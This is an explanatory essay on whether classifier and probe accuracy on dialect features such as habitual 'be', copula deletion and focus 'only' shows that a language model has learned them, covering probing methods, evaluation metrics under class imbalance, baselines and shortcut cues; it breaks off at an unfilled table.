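# Whether classifier accuracy on dialect features shows that a model has learned them

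## What dialect features, classifiers and probes are

A dialect feature is a pattern of grammar, sound or wording that speakers of some varieties of a language use more than speakers of others. Linguists often study language variation by searching transcripts for such features and then looking at how they are spread across speakers and topics. Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022) describe this method in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*. Classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input, can now do much of the searching. Other researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of a language model to find out what the model has picked up about dialect. Both kinds of work produce a score, such as 90% of test sentences labelled correctly. Whether that score shows that the model has learned the feature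 depends on which system produced it and on what "learned" means.

### Four features

Much of this research concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by African Americans. Researchers usually compare it with Mainstream American English, the variety that US schools and publishers treat as standard and that makes up most of the text used to train language models.

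Habitual be is an uninflected "be" that marks a repeated action, as in "I be in my office by 7:30". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, according to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on African American English (AAE), part of an atlas of pidgin and creole languages. The marker also occurs with places and mental states. "Sue be knowing the answer" means that Sue often does something to show that she knows it. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" because pools are found there in many churches, but they reject the same sentence about a single pool, whose location is fixed. The word "be" alone isn't enough to identify the feature because, as Santiago et al. (2022) point out in *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English*, habitual be looks exactly like the other uninflected "be" (as in "she will be late"), which occurs in both AAE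 and general American English.

Copula deletion means leaving out a form of "to be", as in "she fun". Annotators who follow the guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) mark the feature wherever "be" is missing but the standard variety requires it, so they have to mentally supply the verb before they can label it as missing.

In multiple negation, two or more negative words in a clause express a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems". In one subtype, the negated auxiliary moves to the front of the clause, as in "don't nobody know what I had". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) pools three of the pattern's subtypes under one label. Other researchers might label them separately, and a classifier that scores well on the pooled label could still do badly on one of the subtypes.

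Focus "only" is a feature of Indian English in which the word follows what it emphasises, as in "I was there yesterday only". *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (Demszky, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) contrasts that sentence with "I was there just yesterday", which lacks the feature. The paper's data also include a remark that people in Hyderabad "are only stuck with their books", which is labelled as lacking the feature even though it contains "only". Many of the 22 Indian English features studied also occur in other dialects. One is copula deletion, as in the Indian English example "my parents from Gujarat".

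### Features vary within one speaker

The same AAE speaker may say both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher". Lisa Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, lists both as sentences of the variety. Linguists call such a choice a linguistic variable, which Walker, in *Language Variation*, describes as different ways of saying the same thing. The places where a speaker is free to choose make up the variable context, or envelope of variation. In Walker's example, English speakers alternate between "singing" and "singin'", but nobody turns "ring" into "rin'". Anyone who counts how often a speaker uses the "-in'" form has to leave "ring" out, or the rate comes out too low. For the copula, the "is" in "She is a teacher", the forms "I'm" and "it's" lie at the edge of the envelope or outside it, because AAE speakers almost always keep the verb in them.

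A sentence can lack a dialect feature either because the speaker could have used it and didn't, or because there was no opportunity to use it. In "She is a teacher", the speaker could have dropped the copula "is" but kept it, while "They left early" has no copula to drop. An annotator labels both sentences 0 for copula deletion, yet a classifier can get the second one right from almost any property of the sentence. Demszky and colleagues deliberately wrote negative examples where the feature could have occurred. For article omission, for example, they changed "chair is black" to "the chair is black". They argue that such negatives are more informative than ordinary corpus sentences in which the feature happens not to occur.

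Because speakers don't use a dialect feature every time they could, the label applies to a sentence, or to a position in a sentence, rather than to a speaker. Detecting that a speaker uses African American English is therefore not enough to determine whether a particular sentence contains habitual *be*.

### Three systems that produce a score

A feature classifier is any system that predicts whether a dialect feature is present. Published accuracies come from three kinds of classifier, which differ in where the learning took place.

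A fine-tuned detector is an existing language model retrained to detect dialect features. Demszky and colleagues used BERT, which turns each piece of a sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises those vectors layer by layer based on the surrounding words. BERT also places a marker at the start of every input, and the marker's vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole input. For each dialect feature, the detector multiplies this summary vector by a separate list of weights to get a score. Training compares the scores with human labels and adjusts the weights, including those inside BERT. Masis and colleagues built their AAE detector similarly, with one shared BERT and a separate yes-or-no output for each of 17 features.

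In this case, the whole system learned from labelled dialect examples. A good score shows that researchers could turn BERT into a detector. It does not show whether BERT could already distinguish text with the feature from text without it before this training.

Training a probe does not change the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two stages of training. The original model is trained once, on its own task, and is then used only to generate activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The probe, a second and usually much smaller classifier, is then trained on those activations.

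1. Collect sentences and label each one for the feature.
2. Feed them to the frozen model and record the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer. A sentence-level probe takes one vector for the whole sentence; other probes take the vector at the word where the feature occurs.
3. Compute a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant called the bias.
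4. Convert the score to a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and answer "present" if *p* exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5.
5. Adjust *w* and *b*, and nothing else, until the probabilities fit the labels of the training sentences as well as they can.

Take a simplified example with three numbers per vector, where real vectors have hundreds or thousands. Let the activations be *h* = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), the weights *w* = (1, −0.5, 2) and the bias *b* = −1.5. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, which add up to 2.4. Adding the bias lowers the score to 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.71. The probe therefore classifies the feature as present if the threshold is 0.5, but as absent if it is 0.8.

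The language model learns from its training text, normally without any dialect labels, while the probe learns from the labels. Researchers want to use the probe's score as evidence about the model, so they have to keep the probe's own contribution small. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) contrasts probing with ordinary classification, where the aim is to perform well. A probe is meant to measure how easily one can decode a property from the activations, and a large probe may spoil the measurement because it can "learn the task" by itself.

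The third system is a language model prompted in words. De Timmerman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, two smaller commercial models from 2025, five turns of an interview with an AAE speaker and asked whether a given feature occurred anywhere in them. The prompt contained the feature's name, a definition, an example and annotation guidelines. The model had to answer true or false and, if true, quote the words that triggered the answer. The researchers asked each question five times and took the majority answer. In a variant, each model wrote its own instructions.

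Prompting a model does not change its weights. The model relies on what it learned earlier, from text that outsiders mostly cannot inspect, and on information in the prompt. A careful reader who had never heard AAE could find a fair number of habitual be's using a definition and an example. A prompted model may likewise answer correctly by applying the definition, without having learned the grammar beforehand.

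### Three things "learned" can mean

The weakest reading is that the feature is decodable: some probe can recover the label from the model's activations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives this a precise form. Write *Z* for the label and *h* for the activation vector. The information that the activations carry about the label is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

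where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations and H(*Z* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the remainder directly, but a probe puts a ceiling on it. The probe's average loss, which for each sentence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, cannot in expectation fall below H(*Z* | *h*). Suppose habitual be occurs in half the sentences, so that the initial uncertainty is one bit, and the probe's average loss on a large set of new sentences is 0.3 bits. Then the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. A successful probe on new examples is all the evidence that decodability needs.

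The formula doesn't depend on where the information comes from, so the stronger claim that the model represents this feature apart from whatever accompanies it needs separate support. Demszky and colleagues describe dialects as collections of correlated features, and a sentence with habitual "be" is more likely than most to contain a dropped copula or casual vocabulary. Harding notes that a single set of activations can carry information about several properties at once. If the activations encode informality, and informality correlates with habitual "be" in the data, then a probe can decode the label even if nothing in the model corresponds specifically to habitual "be".

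Evidence that a model represents a dialect feature separately has to come from examples in which the feature and what usually accompanies it occur one without the other. These include minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in whether the feature is present, and difficult negative examples, such as the "only" in the sentence about Hyderabad. The method in *Conditional probing* (2021) can also help. It measures how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline, which for a dialect feature might be a plain list of the words in the sentence.

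Harding gives the ordinary probe more credit. She holds that success on unseen inputs already shows that the correlation generalises and is more than a coincidence. That conclusion seems too hasty for dialect data. When the unseen sentences come from the same corpus as the training sentences, the dialect features still occur alongside the same other properties, such as informality. A probe that relies on informality will then generalise just as well as one that relies on the grammar.

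The strongest reading is that the model uses the feature in its behaviour, for instance when it predicts the next word after "Sue be" or works out whether Sue is at the grocery store now or goes there regularly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) lists, among the main alternative explanations of a high probing score, that the activations contain the information but the model makes its predictions without it. Evidence that the model uses the feature requires an intervention. In Harding's version, the experimenter reduces the information about the feature in the activation vector, leaves the vector otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. What counts as worse depends on the task, and a model might use a feature for one task but not for another. De Timmerman and colleagues tested detection and production separately by having the models label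 features and also continue the interviews from a prompt that did not mention dialect.

Philosophers often say that a system represents something only if it uses the information. Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. A vector misrepresents a sentence when it leads the rest of the model to treat the sentence as having a label it does not have. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. The claim of a separate representation, as stated above, is more modest than either view because it concerns only what the activations distinguish. When a paper uses "represents" based only on a probe, the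 word may mean no more than "decodable".

The three claims do not apply equally well to the three systems. A fine-tuned detector is trained to encode the label in its last layer, so decodability there is almost guaranteed, and the open question is whether the detector relies on the feature itself or on others that occur with it. A prompted model's answers are behaviour and do not directly show its activations. Even as behavioural evidence, they need careful interpretation. Millière warns that high accuracy on a syntactic task does not straightforwardly show the corresponding competence unless the experiment has ruled out shallow heuristics.

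### Why accuracy cannot choose between them

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly. Researchers measure it on test data kept separate from the training data, because a classifier can score perfectly on its training sentences by memorizing their labels. Demszky and colleagues, for example, split 100 annotated transcripts of Indian English conversation into 50 for training (9,392 utterances) and 50 for testing (9,667). A prompted model needs no such training set, though its developers may have trained it on text that includes the test sentences.

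A probe for habitual be might label 95% of its test sentences correctly for any of four reasons. The model's activations may mark recurring events, and the model may use this information to predict the next word. Or the activations may mark recurring events, but with no effect on any output. If the positive examples came from interviews and the negatives from newspapers, the activations may carry only the difference between speech and print. Or they may carry little more than the identity of the words, and the probe may have memorised which words are labelled "present". All four explanations are also compatible with 99% accuracy.

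A low score is also inconclusive, because a probe that is too simple or was trained on too few examples can miss information that is in the activations. Belinkov reports that researchers have often taken a low score to mean that the property is absent.

An experimenter has to change the experiment to tell the cases apart. Control tasks give the probe arbitrary labels that it can only memorise, which shows how much of a score the probe could have produced by itself. Shortcuts are cues that predict the label without being the feature, such as differences between interviews and newspapers. Test sentences without these cues expose a classifier that relied on them. Only an intervention on the model's activations gives evidence about whether the model uses what the probe found.

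## Choosing the metric and the score to beat

A reader should check that a classifier scored well before asking why. Most dialect features are rare, so a program that does not use the sentence as input can still label a rare feature almost perfectly. In the Indian English transcripts that Demszky and colleagues used, the linguist Claudia Lange marked 71 copula omissions in 19,059 utterances. A program that always answers "absent" gets the other 18,988 right and scores 99.6%. This score is called the majority baseline because it comes from always giving the most common answer. A classifier that labeled copula omission in these data with 95% accuracy would score below the baseline.

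### What rarity does to accuracy, precision and recall

The usual metrics all come from four counts. Among sentences that contain the feature, true positives (TP) are those the classifier labels "present", and false negatives (FN) are those it labels "absent". Among sentences without the feature, true negatives (TN) are those it labels "absent", and false positives (FP) are those it labels "present".

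- Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of all sentences.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of sentences with the feature that the classifier finds.
- Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of sentences without the feature that it leaves alone.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged sentences that really have the feature.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two.

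Suppose a detector for copula omission has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It finds about 64 of Lange's 71 examples, but it also flags a tenth of the 18,988 other utterances, about 1,899. A linguist studying copula omission would have to read 1,963 utterances to get 64 examples, a precision of about 3%.

| Metric | Always "absent" | Detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
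| Accuracy | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined (software usually prints 0) | 3.3% |
| F1 for "present" | 0 | 0.06 |
| Weighted F1 (explained below) | 0.994 | 0.944 |

The program that flags nothing scores higher than the detector on both accuracy and weighted F1. Yet the detector has learned something, since copula omission is nearly nine times as common in the utterances it flags as in the whole corpus. It isn't good enough for a feature this rare. At the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.7% for half of its flagged utterances to be correct.

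Precision also depends on the share of test sentences that have the feature. The detector above has 90% precision when half the sentences have it, but about 53% when one in nine does. Researchers often choose this share themselves. For example, Porwal, Rozet and colleagues (2025) built the data sets for *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* to a preset ratio of positive to negative examples. There is no reason to expect the precision from such a set to hold in a corpus where the feature appears once in 270 utterances.

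Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix, so some researchers average them into balanced accuracy, which is 50% for the program that always answers "absent". The example detector scores 90%, but this doesn't show that it raised 1,899 false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which is about early oesophageal cancer, raises the same objection to balanced accuracy in medical screening.

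Specificity depends on which negatives the test contains. A detector for dropped copulas could correctly ignore nearly all utterances like "They left early", which have no copula to drop, and still wrongly flag "She is a teacher" half the time.

### Weighted F1

The F1 in the table is for the "present" class. One can also compute an F1 for "absent", and weighted F1 averages the two in proportion to the number of sentences in each class. Porwal and colleagues preferred weighted F1 to accuracy because their classes were unequal in size, but it does little to correct for that imbalance because the larger class counts for more in the average.

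In *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation*, Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish habitual "be" from other uses of "be" in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews. Every sentence contained exactly one "be", so the classifiers could not identify the habitual sentences from the presence of the word alone. The test set had 52 habitual and 402 non-habitual sentences, and the reported scores are averages over ten rounds of training and testing.

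One system was a small Transformer, the same type of network as BERT. Its only input was single words and word pairs (n-grams) from the four words on either side of "be". It reached a weighted F1 of 0.83, but its F1 on the habitual class was 0.01.

A classifier that always answers "non-habitual" does equally well. On the non-habitual class, its precision is 402/454 = 0.885 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.94. On the habitual class, its F1 is 0. The weighted average F1 is 0.885 × 0.94 + 0.115 × 0 = 0.83.

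Previlon and colleagues then added grammatical information in several forms. A part-of-speech window lists the word class of each word near "be". Part-of-speech rules are true-or-false checks, taken mostly from the linguistic literature, such as whether a pronoun comes before "be" and a verb in "-ing" after it. Dependency patterns record how "be" connects to other words, for instance whether an auxiliary such as "would" attaches to it, which is evidence against habitual be. The researchers also wrote more rules after studying the errors of an earlier version. The table leaves out the runs with synthetic training sentences and compares the Transformer with an ensemble of three simpler classifiers.

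| Input | Ensemble: weighted F1 | Ensemble: habitual F1 | Transformer: weighted F1 | Transformer: habitual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams only | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| N-grams and part-of-speech window | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Part-of-speech rules only | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Both kinds of syntactic rule | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| The same with the extra rules | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
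| The same with the extra rules and the window | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The ensemble's weighted F1 rises by 10 points from the first row to the last, while its habitual F1 rises by 54. A score of 0.83 is both the weighted F1 of a system that found almost no habitual be and the best habitual F1, so anyone who quotes it has to say which F1 they mean.

The gain shows that word classes and syntactic rules make habitual "be" much easier to identify, but the words alone may still contain the information needed. The training set had only 465 habitual sentences, which may have been too few for a Transformer to learn the grammar from n-grams.

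The ensemble's F1 of 0.29 in the first row is also less impressive than it looks. When the score is F1 on a rare class, the baseline to beat is a program that always answers "present". Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence π, the share of sentences with the feature, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). With 52 positives in 454 sentences, that is 0.21. The same baseline beats one result from De Timmerman and colleagues. Copula deletion occurred in 30 of their 100 interview segments, so always answering "present" would score 0.46, while GPT-4.1 mini, working from instructions it had written itself, scored 0.43.

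Weighted F1 also matched the majority baseline in a test by Porwal and colleagues. They asked LLaMA 3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to label 1,000 sentences, 430 of them with habitual be. Without examples in the prompt, the model had a weighted F1 of 0.41, the same as always answering "non-habitual". It found 4% of the habitual sentences, which readers know only because the researchers published recall for each class.

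### ROC-AUC and average precision

All the metrics so far depend on the threshold a researcher sets for classifying a feature as "present". Two others need no threshold because they measure how well the classifier's scores rank the sentences.

ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the classification threshold changes. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random sentence with the feature higher than a random sentence without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

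Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each true example in a list ranked from highest score to lowest. It summarises the precision-recall curve. A random ranking has an expected average precision equal to the prevalence, so *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a medical paper, divides average precision by prevalence to show how far a model beats chance.

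If a classifier ranks ten sentences and the two that have the feature come first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The first positive outscores all eight negatives and the second outscores six, so ROC-AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. If negatives were ten times as common, with the same share of them above each positive, the second positive would drop from 4th place to 22nd, below 20 negatives. ROC-AUC would still be 0.875, but average precision would fall to (1/1 + 2/22)/2, or about 0.55.

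Masis and colleagues published both metrics for ten features of Indian English. Detectors trained with hand-written negative examples averaged a ROC-AUC of 86.8% and an average precision of 25.8%. (These names follow the column headings of the results table, whose caption wrongly describes ROC-AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve.)

The two figures are compatible because the features are rare. By Lange's counts, the average feature occurs in about 1.2% of utterances, so 25.8% is about twenty times what a random ranking would get. A ROC-AUC of 86.8% means that, on average, 13% of the negatives rank above a true example, or about 2,500 in a corpus of 19,000 utterances.

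Rarity is only part of the explanation. Lange marked 24 cases of focus "itself" ("he is doing engineering in Delhi itself") and 24 of the resumptive object pronoun ("my old life I want to spend it in India"). With the same detectors, average precision was 74.8% for focus "itself" and 2.5% for the resumptive pronoun. Focus "itself" always contains that particular word, but finding the resumptive pronoun requires detecting that "it" repeats an object already named. For copula omission, ROC-AUC was 73.8% and average precision was 2.1%, which is roughly six times chance but of little use to someone searching a corpus.

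The choice between the two metrics can also reverse a comparison. Demszky and colleagues trained one detector on 113 hand-written examples and another on 9,392 labelled utterances. The first scored slightly higher on ROC-AUC (0.848 against 0.842), which supports the paper's claim that a few minimal pairs can be as effective as thousands of labelled examples. But it scored clearly lower on average precision (0.269 against 0.392), as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

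Which metric deserves more trust is a matter of dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misinterpret specificity, as anyone might who hears "90%" and doesn't think of 1,899 false alarms. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally better for imbalanced data. They rewrite the two areas as

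ROC-AUC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*)],

where E is the average over the scores *t* of the true examples, FPR(*t*) is the share of negatives that score above *t*, and *F*(*t*) is the share of all sentences that do. Near the top of the ranking *F*(*t*) is small, so mistakes there cost more in the second formula. ROC-AUC charges the same for a mistake anywhere. On this view the choice depends on which mistakes matter, and imbalance by itself doesn't settle it.

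For dialect features, the right metric seems to depend on the question. A linguist who reads a ranked list from the top needs average precision. Someone who asks whether a model's activations distinguish habitual "be" from other uses of "be" can justify ROC-AUC, because it doesn't depend on how common the feature is in a given corpus, which is not a fact about the model. This holds only if the negatives are sentences where the feature could have occurred. Otherwise, a high ROC-AUC may come mostly from easy negatives.

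McDermott and colleagues also warn that selecting models by PR-AUC favours groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, and selection by PR-AUC worsened the ranking within the second group. In dialect data, Masis and colleagues found AAE features less often in interviews from Rochester than in those from Princeville, so a detector chosen by PR-AUC could end up least reliable for Rochester speakers.

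When a corpus has no labels, researchers sometimes check only the utterances that a model ranks highest. Masis and colleagues checked the top 100 CORAAL utterances for each AAE feature and reported the percentage that contained it. The word "finna", which marks something about to happen, occurs only 35 times in that corpus, so the highest possible score was 35%. All three methods they compared reached that maximum, but it still counts as a low score in an average over 17 features.

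### What to report

A paper that reports an average should also give precision, recall and F1 for the "present" class, and the number of positive and negative test sentences. Readers can use these numbers to catch mistakes. For example, Porwal and colleagues write that 162 of the 198 sentences in their test of multiple negation contain the feature. But the scores they give for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (precision 0.78, recall 1.00 on positives and 0.94 on negatives) are possible only with about 37 positives. Their table of data sets lists that number under habitual be.

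Each score also needs a baseline in the same metric. For accuracy and weighted F1, the baseline is the score from always giving the majority answer. For F1 on the rare class, it is the score from always answering "present". The baseline is 0.5 for ROC-AUC and the feature's prevalence for average precision. Where a word search is possible, it is a harder baseline to beat. Demszky and colleagues found that searching for "itself" or "only" detects the corresponding focus feature with a ROC-AUC above 0.85.

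A score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. If Lange had overlooked 20 copula omissions, a tenth of a percent of the utterances, a detector that found those 20, the 71 Lange labeled, and nothing else would have a measured precision of 78%. Demszky and colleagues checked their detectors' apparent errors and found that some were errors in Lange's labels, especially for focus "only".

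The usual check is to have a second person label some of the sentences independently. Raw agreement is misleading for rare features, since two people who each marked a random 1% of sentences would agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Demszky and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for the labels they added, based on a tenth of the examples. That figure doesn't cover Lange's labels. For AAE, Previlon and colleagues had each document annotated once, and De Timmerman and colleagues relied on a single linguist, so neither study shows how far two experts would agree. Scoring the second annotator against the first, as if the second were a classifier, gives a useful F1 to compare systems with. A system that beats it may have learned the first annotator's habits as well as the feature.

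Agreement also doesn't show what the label covers. Previlon and colleagues counted sentences such as "I be the truth" as habitual because they have the same structure as habitual sentences, even though they describe no repeated action. Their scores therefore concern the uninflected form of "be" and are weaker evidence of whether a classifier can recognise habitual meaning.

Finally, each score needs an interval, because rare features leave few positives to test on. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves are especially imprecise when samples are small and classes very unequal. De Timmerman and colleagues had 100 segments, 12 of them with habitual *be*. The detector from Masis and colleagues found 11 of the 12 and raised one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.917. De Timmerman and colleagues then drew 100 segments at random from the same set, allowing repeats, and recomputed the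 score. They did this 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 0.667 to 1.

This method, the bootstrap, fails when a system makes no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on and the researchers' own prompt, labelled habitual *be* perfectly, and its interval ran from 1 to 1 because no resample can contain an error that the sample lacks. An exact binomial interval for recall, based on 12 successes out of 12, runs from about 0.74 to 1. Even that may be too narrow, since it treats the segments as independent and some come from the same speaker.

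## Finding what a sentence-level classifier relies on

A classifier that beats its baseline is using something in the sentences that predicts the label. That may be the dialect feature, but it may also be the topic, sentence length, punctuation, a single word or another feature of the same dialect. Classifiers that take one vector for a whole sentence are especially likely to use such shortcuts, because the vector combines all of this information and the label doesn't show which part matters.

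### How a sentence becomes one vector

A language model computes a vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers reduce these to a single vector in three main ways. Mean pooling averages all the token vectors. BERT-style detectors use the start marker's vector, which can carry information from every word because BERT processes text in both directions. For models such as Llama, which process text from left to right, researchers use the last token's vector because it is the only one that can reflect the whole sentence. That token is usually a full stop or a question mark.

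Mean pooling makes the problem easy to see. If a sentence has *n* tokens with vectors *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, a linear probe computes

*s* = *w*·(*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n* + *b* = (*w*·*h*₁ + … + *w*·*h*ₙ)/*n* + *b*.

In effect, the probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose an invented probe has a bias of −0.2, and a positive *s* means "present". In a ten-token sentence where habitual "be" scores 3 and the other tokens score 0, *s* is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the answer is "present". In a thirty-token sentence, the same "be" adds only 0.1, so *s* is −0.1 and the answer changes to "absent". If a ten-token sentence has no "be" but "ain't" and "nobody" score 2 each, *s* is 0.2, so the probe wrongly answers "present", with a higher score than for the ten-token sentence that contains "be".

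The network weights the words when it combines them into the vector of the start marker or the last token, so a short word like "be" can have more influence than it would in a plain average. In a frozen model, those weights come from training on text prediction, not on detecting habitual be. Fine-tuning can give "be" more weight, but it will do the same for any other word that helps to fit the labels.

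Researchers can sometimes remove a cue from the input. Demszky and colleagues stripped the punctuation from their utterances, since speech recognisers often produce none. That ruled out commas and full stops as shortcuts, but it also removed useful information. Without punctuation, "Both girls I have never left them alone till now" looks as if it has a fronted object, "both girls", that "them" refers back to, but the original transcript had three sentences: "Two kids. Both girls. I have never left them alone till now."

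Such cleaning leaves the dialect's other features in the sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 100 sentences with habitual "be" and 100 with some other "be". Other AAE features, such as a dropped copula, occur in 60 of the habitual sentences and 10 of the rest. A classifier that detects any of these other features but doesn't use "be" correctly labels 60 habitual sentences "present" and 90 of the rest "absent". Its accuracy is 75% (150 of 200), compared with a majority baseline of 50%, and its precision is 86% (60 of 70).

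Dialect features do occur together in real speech, and more often in longer stretches of text. De Timmerman and colleagues annotated 100 interview segments for five AAE features and found at least one feature in 63 segments and more than one in 22. Each segment was five turns long, so a smaller share of single sentences will contain more than one feature.

### A document classifier with a perfect score

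Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell transcripts of Indian English conversation from transcripts in the Santa Barbara Corpus, a collection of American conversations. They trained it on half of each corpus and tested it on the other half. The classifier labelled every test transcript correctly, but this result gave almost no evidence about whether it had learned dialect features.

They then tested whether the classifier's output could measure dialect density, the number of dialect features in a passage relative to its length. They ranked the Indian transcripts by the classifier's probability and compared this ranking with one based on the density of the features Lange had marked by hand. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.17.

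The competing measures were based on individual features. For each utterance, the researchers summed the probabilities from their feature detectors and divided by the number of tokens. They also counted matches from simple word searches. The table includes D′, the difference between the average Indian and average American scores divided by the typical spread within each group.

| Measure of density | Rank correlation with annotated density | Accuracy, Indian or American | D′ |
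|---|---|---|---|
| Document classifier | −0.17 | 1.00 | 14.48 |
| Feature detectors trained on corpus examples | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| Feature detectors trained on hand-written pairs | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Word searches | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

Demszky and colleagues suggest that the document classifier was responding to other information, such as topics or the names of people and places. This is plausible, since a conversation that mentions Hyderabad is easy to identify as Indian from the name alone, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a D′ of 14.48 means that the spread within each group was below about 0.07. Nearly all the Indian transcripts must have had similar scores, and their order depended on small differences that the classifier wasn't trained to get right. A classifier that relied entirely on dialect features might also rank transcripts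 badly if each one contained more than enough features to identify the dialect. The result does rule out using the perfect accuracy as evidence that the classifier tracks the features.

The 0.83 should also be interpreted with caution. The researchers point out that the detectors behind it learned from the same kind of annotation they were then compared with. Word searches, which involve no learning, reached 0.71. The researchers could write search patterns for four features in Lange's set, and those four account for 1,207 of the 2,347 instances she marked. Copula omission accounts for 71, so a measure can follow overall density closely and still miss every dropped copula.

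### Features with and without a keyword

The scores for individual features show the same divide. The table gives ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance) for the detectors with a separate output for each feature.

| Feature | Example | Trained on corpus examples | Trained on hand-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus "itself" | he is doing engineering in Delhi itself | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| Focus "only" | I was there yesterday only | 0.911 | 0.938 |
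| Invariant tag | the children are outside, isn't it? | 0.985 | 0.925 |
| Non-initial "is there" | every year inflation is there | 0.992 | 0.879 |
| "And all" | then she did her schooling and all | – | 0.991 |
| Left dislocation | my father, he works for a solar company | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| Copula omission | my parents from Gujarat | 0.641 | 0.746 |
| Article omission | chair is black | – | 0.658 |
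| Preposition omission | I went another school | – | 0.648 |
| Object omission | she doesn't like | – | 0.563 |

The first five features contain a fixed word or phrase, and the researchers could write a search pattern for each. The last four consist of a missing word. A second design, which put the name of the feature into the input, did worse on them: 0.54 for copula omission after training on corpus examples, 0.50 for prepositions and 0.49 for objects. (The scores for "and all" and for articles, prepositions and objects come from a small test set of 367 examples.)

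A ROC-AUC of 0.96 for focus "itself" mostly reflects how easy it is to tell sentences that contain "itself" from sentences that don't. A researcher has to test a detector only on sentences with the word to learn whether it separates the focus use from the ordinary one. Demszky and colleagues give a few such cases. On the remark about people in Hyderabad and their books, the detector trained on corpus utterances wrongly labelled the feature present, as the word search had. The detector trained on a handful of minimal pairs labelled that remark correctly but was wrong about "Only in India there is manual work".

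The detector's success on left dislocation is more interesting because no single word identifies the feature. A noun followed directly by a pronoun, as in "those Muslims they got very angry", might still identify it. Measuring how much the detector uses beyond such pairs would require comparing it with a classifier restricted to word pairs.

For copula omission, the sampled errors suggest what the detectors responded to, which an overall score could not have revealed. The false alarms include "June nineteen eighty-six", "Not in the class" and "The tendency to". These have no verb, but they are fragments rather than clauses missing "is". Both detectors missed "his grandfather still working" and "Everybody so worried about the exams and studies", which are clear cases of copula omission. The sample is tiny, but these errors are consistent with a detector that responds to short verbless utterances.

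### What prompted models mistake for the feature

Other features can similarly mislead a model that answers a written question about a sentence, even though no sentence-level probe is involved. Porwal and colleagues examined the errors of two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3-8B-Instruct. The sentences wrongly labelled as multiple negation included "We was in Pentecost holiness and I wasn't allowed to smoke" and "Because he ain't been back to finish yet". Neither has more than one negative word in a clause. The first also has "we was", a feature of AAE, and the second has "ain't", which speakers of many kinds of English use. The researchers suspected that any non-standard form makes the models more likely to answer "present", but they thought they had too little evidence to characterise the effect and did not measure it.

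To measure informality, one of the researchers or an assistant marked each sentence by hand as informal if it had unusual punctuation, a missing subject or a run-on structure. A logistic regression then predicted GPT-4o mini's answer from this mark and the correct label. Including the correct label matters because informal sentences might really contain the feature more often.

| Feature and prompt | Coefficient for informality | *p* |
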